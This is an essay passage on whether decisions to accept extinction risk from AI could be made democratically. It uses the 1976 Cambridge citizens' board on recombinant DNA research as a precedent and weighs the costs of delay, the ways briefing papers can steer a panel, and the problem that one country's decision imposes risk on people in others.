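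One objection to democratic decisions is that they take time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But at the example's rate, a six-month delay for public deliberation would cost society $0.2 trillion. The delay would be worthwhile if deliberation lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.0025 percentage points on average. Governments could also start deliberating before the technology was ready, so that there was no delay.

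Most people can't check an estimate of existential risk, so one partial solution is to let experts estimate the risk and let citizens decide whether to accept it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried something similar in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The city council halted the riskier experiments and set up a board of residents, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer, to hear scientists on both sides. After several months, the board recommended allowing the work with somewhat stricter precautions than the national rules required, and the council agreed.

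The Cambridge residents reached a sensible decision on a technical subject in about half a year. But their task was easier than a public panel on AI would face, because they could rely on detailed national safety rules and didn't have to choose between expert estimates that differed by a factor of ten or more. Shulman and Thornley also cite a survey showing that opinions about extinction shift with how people present the question. Whoever wrote the panel's briefing papers could therefore steer the result, so both sides would need a say in them.

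National borders are the most difficult obstacle. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfectly democratic American decision would impose the risk on the other 96% without their vote. Asking everyone for consent wouldn't work either, since a single refusal could block a technology that might save millions of lives. A treaty could give more countries a say, but some of the governments signing it would be unelected. Without a treaty, a government could at least publish its estimate of the risk and its reasons for accepting it, and hear objections from other countries before allowing a launch.
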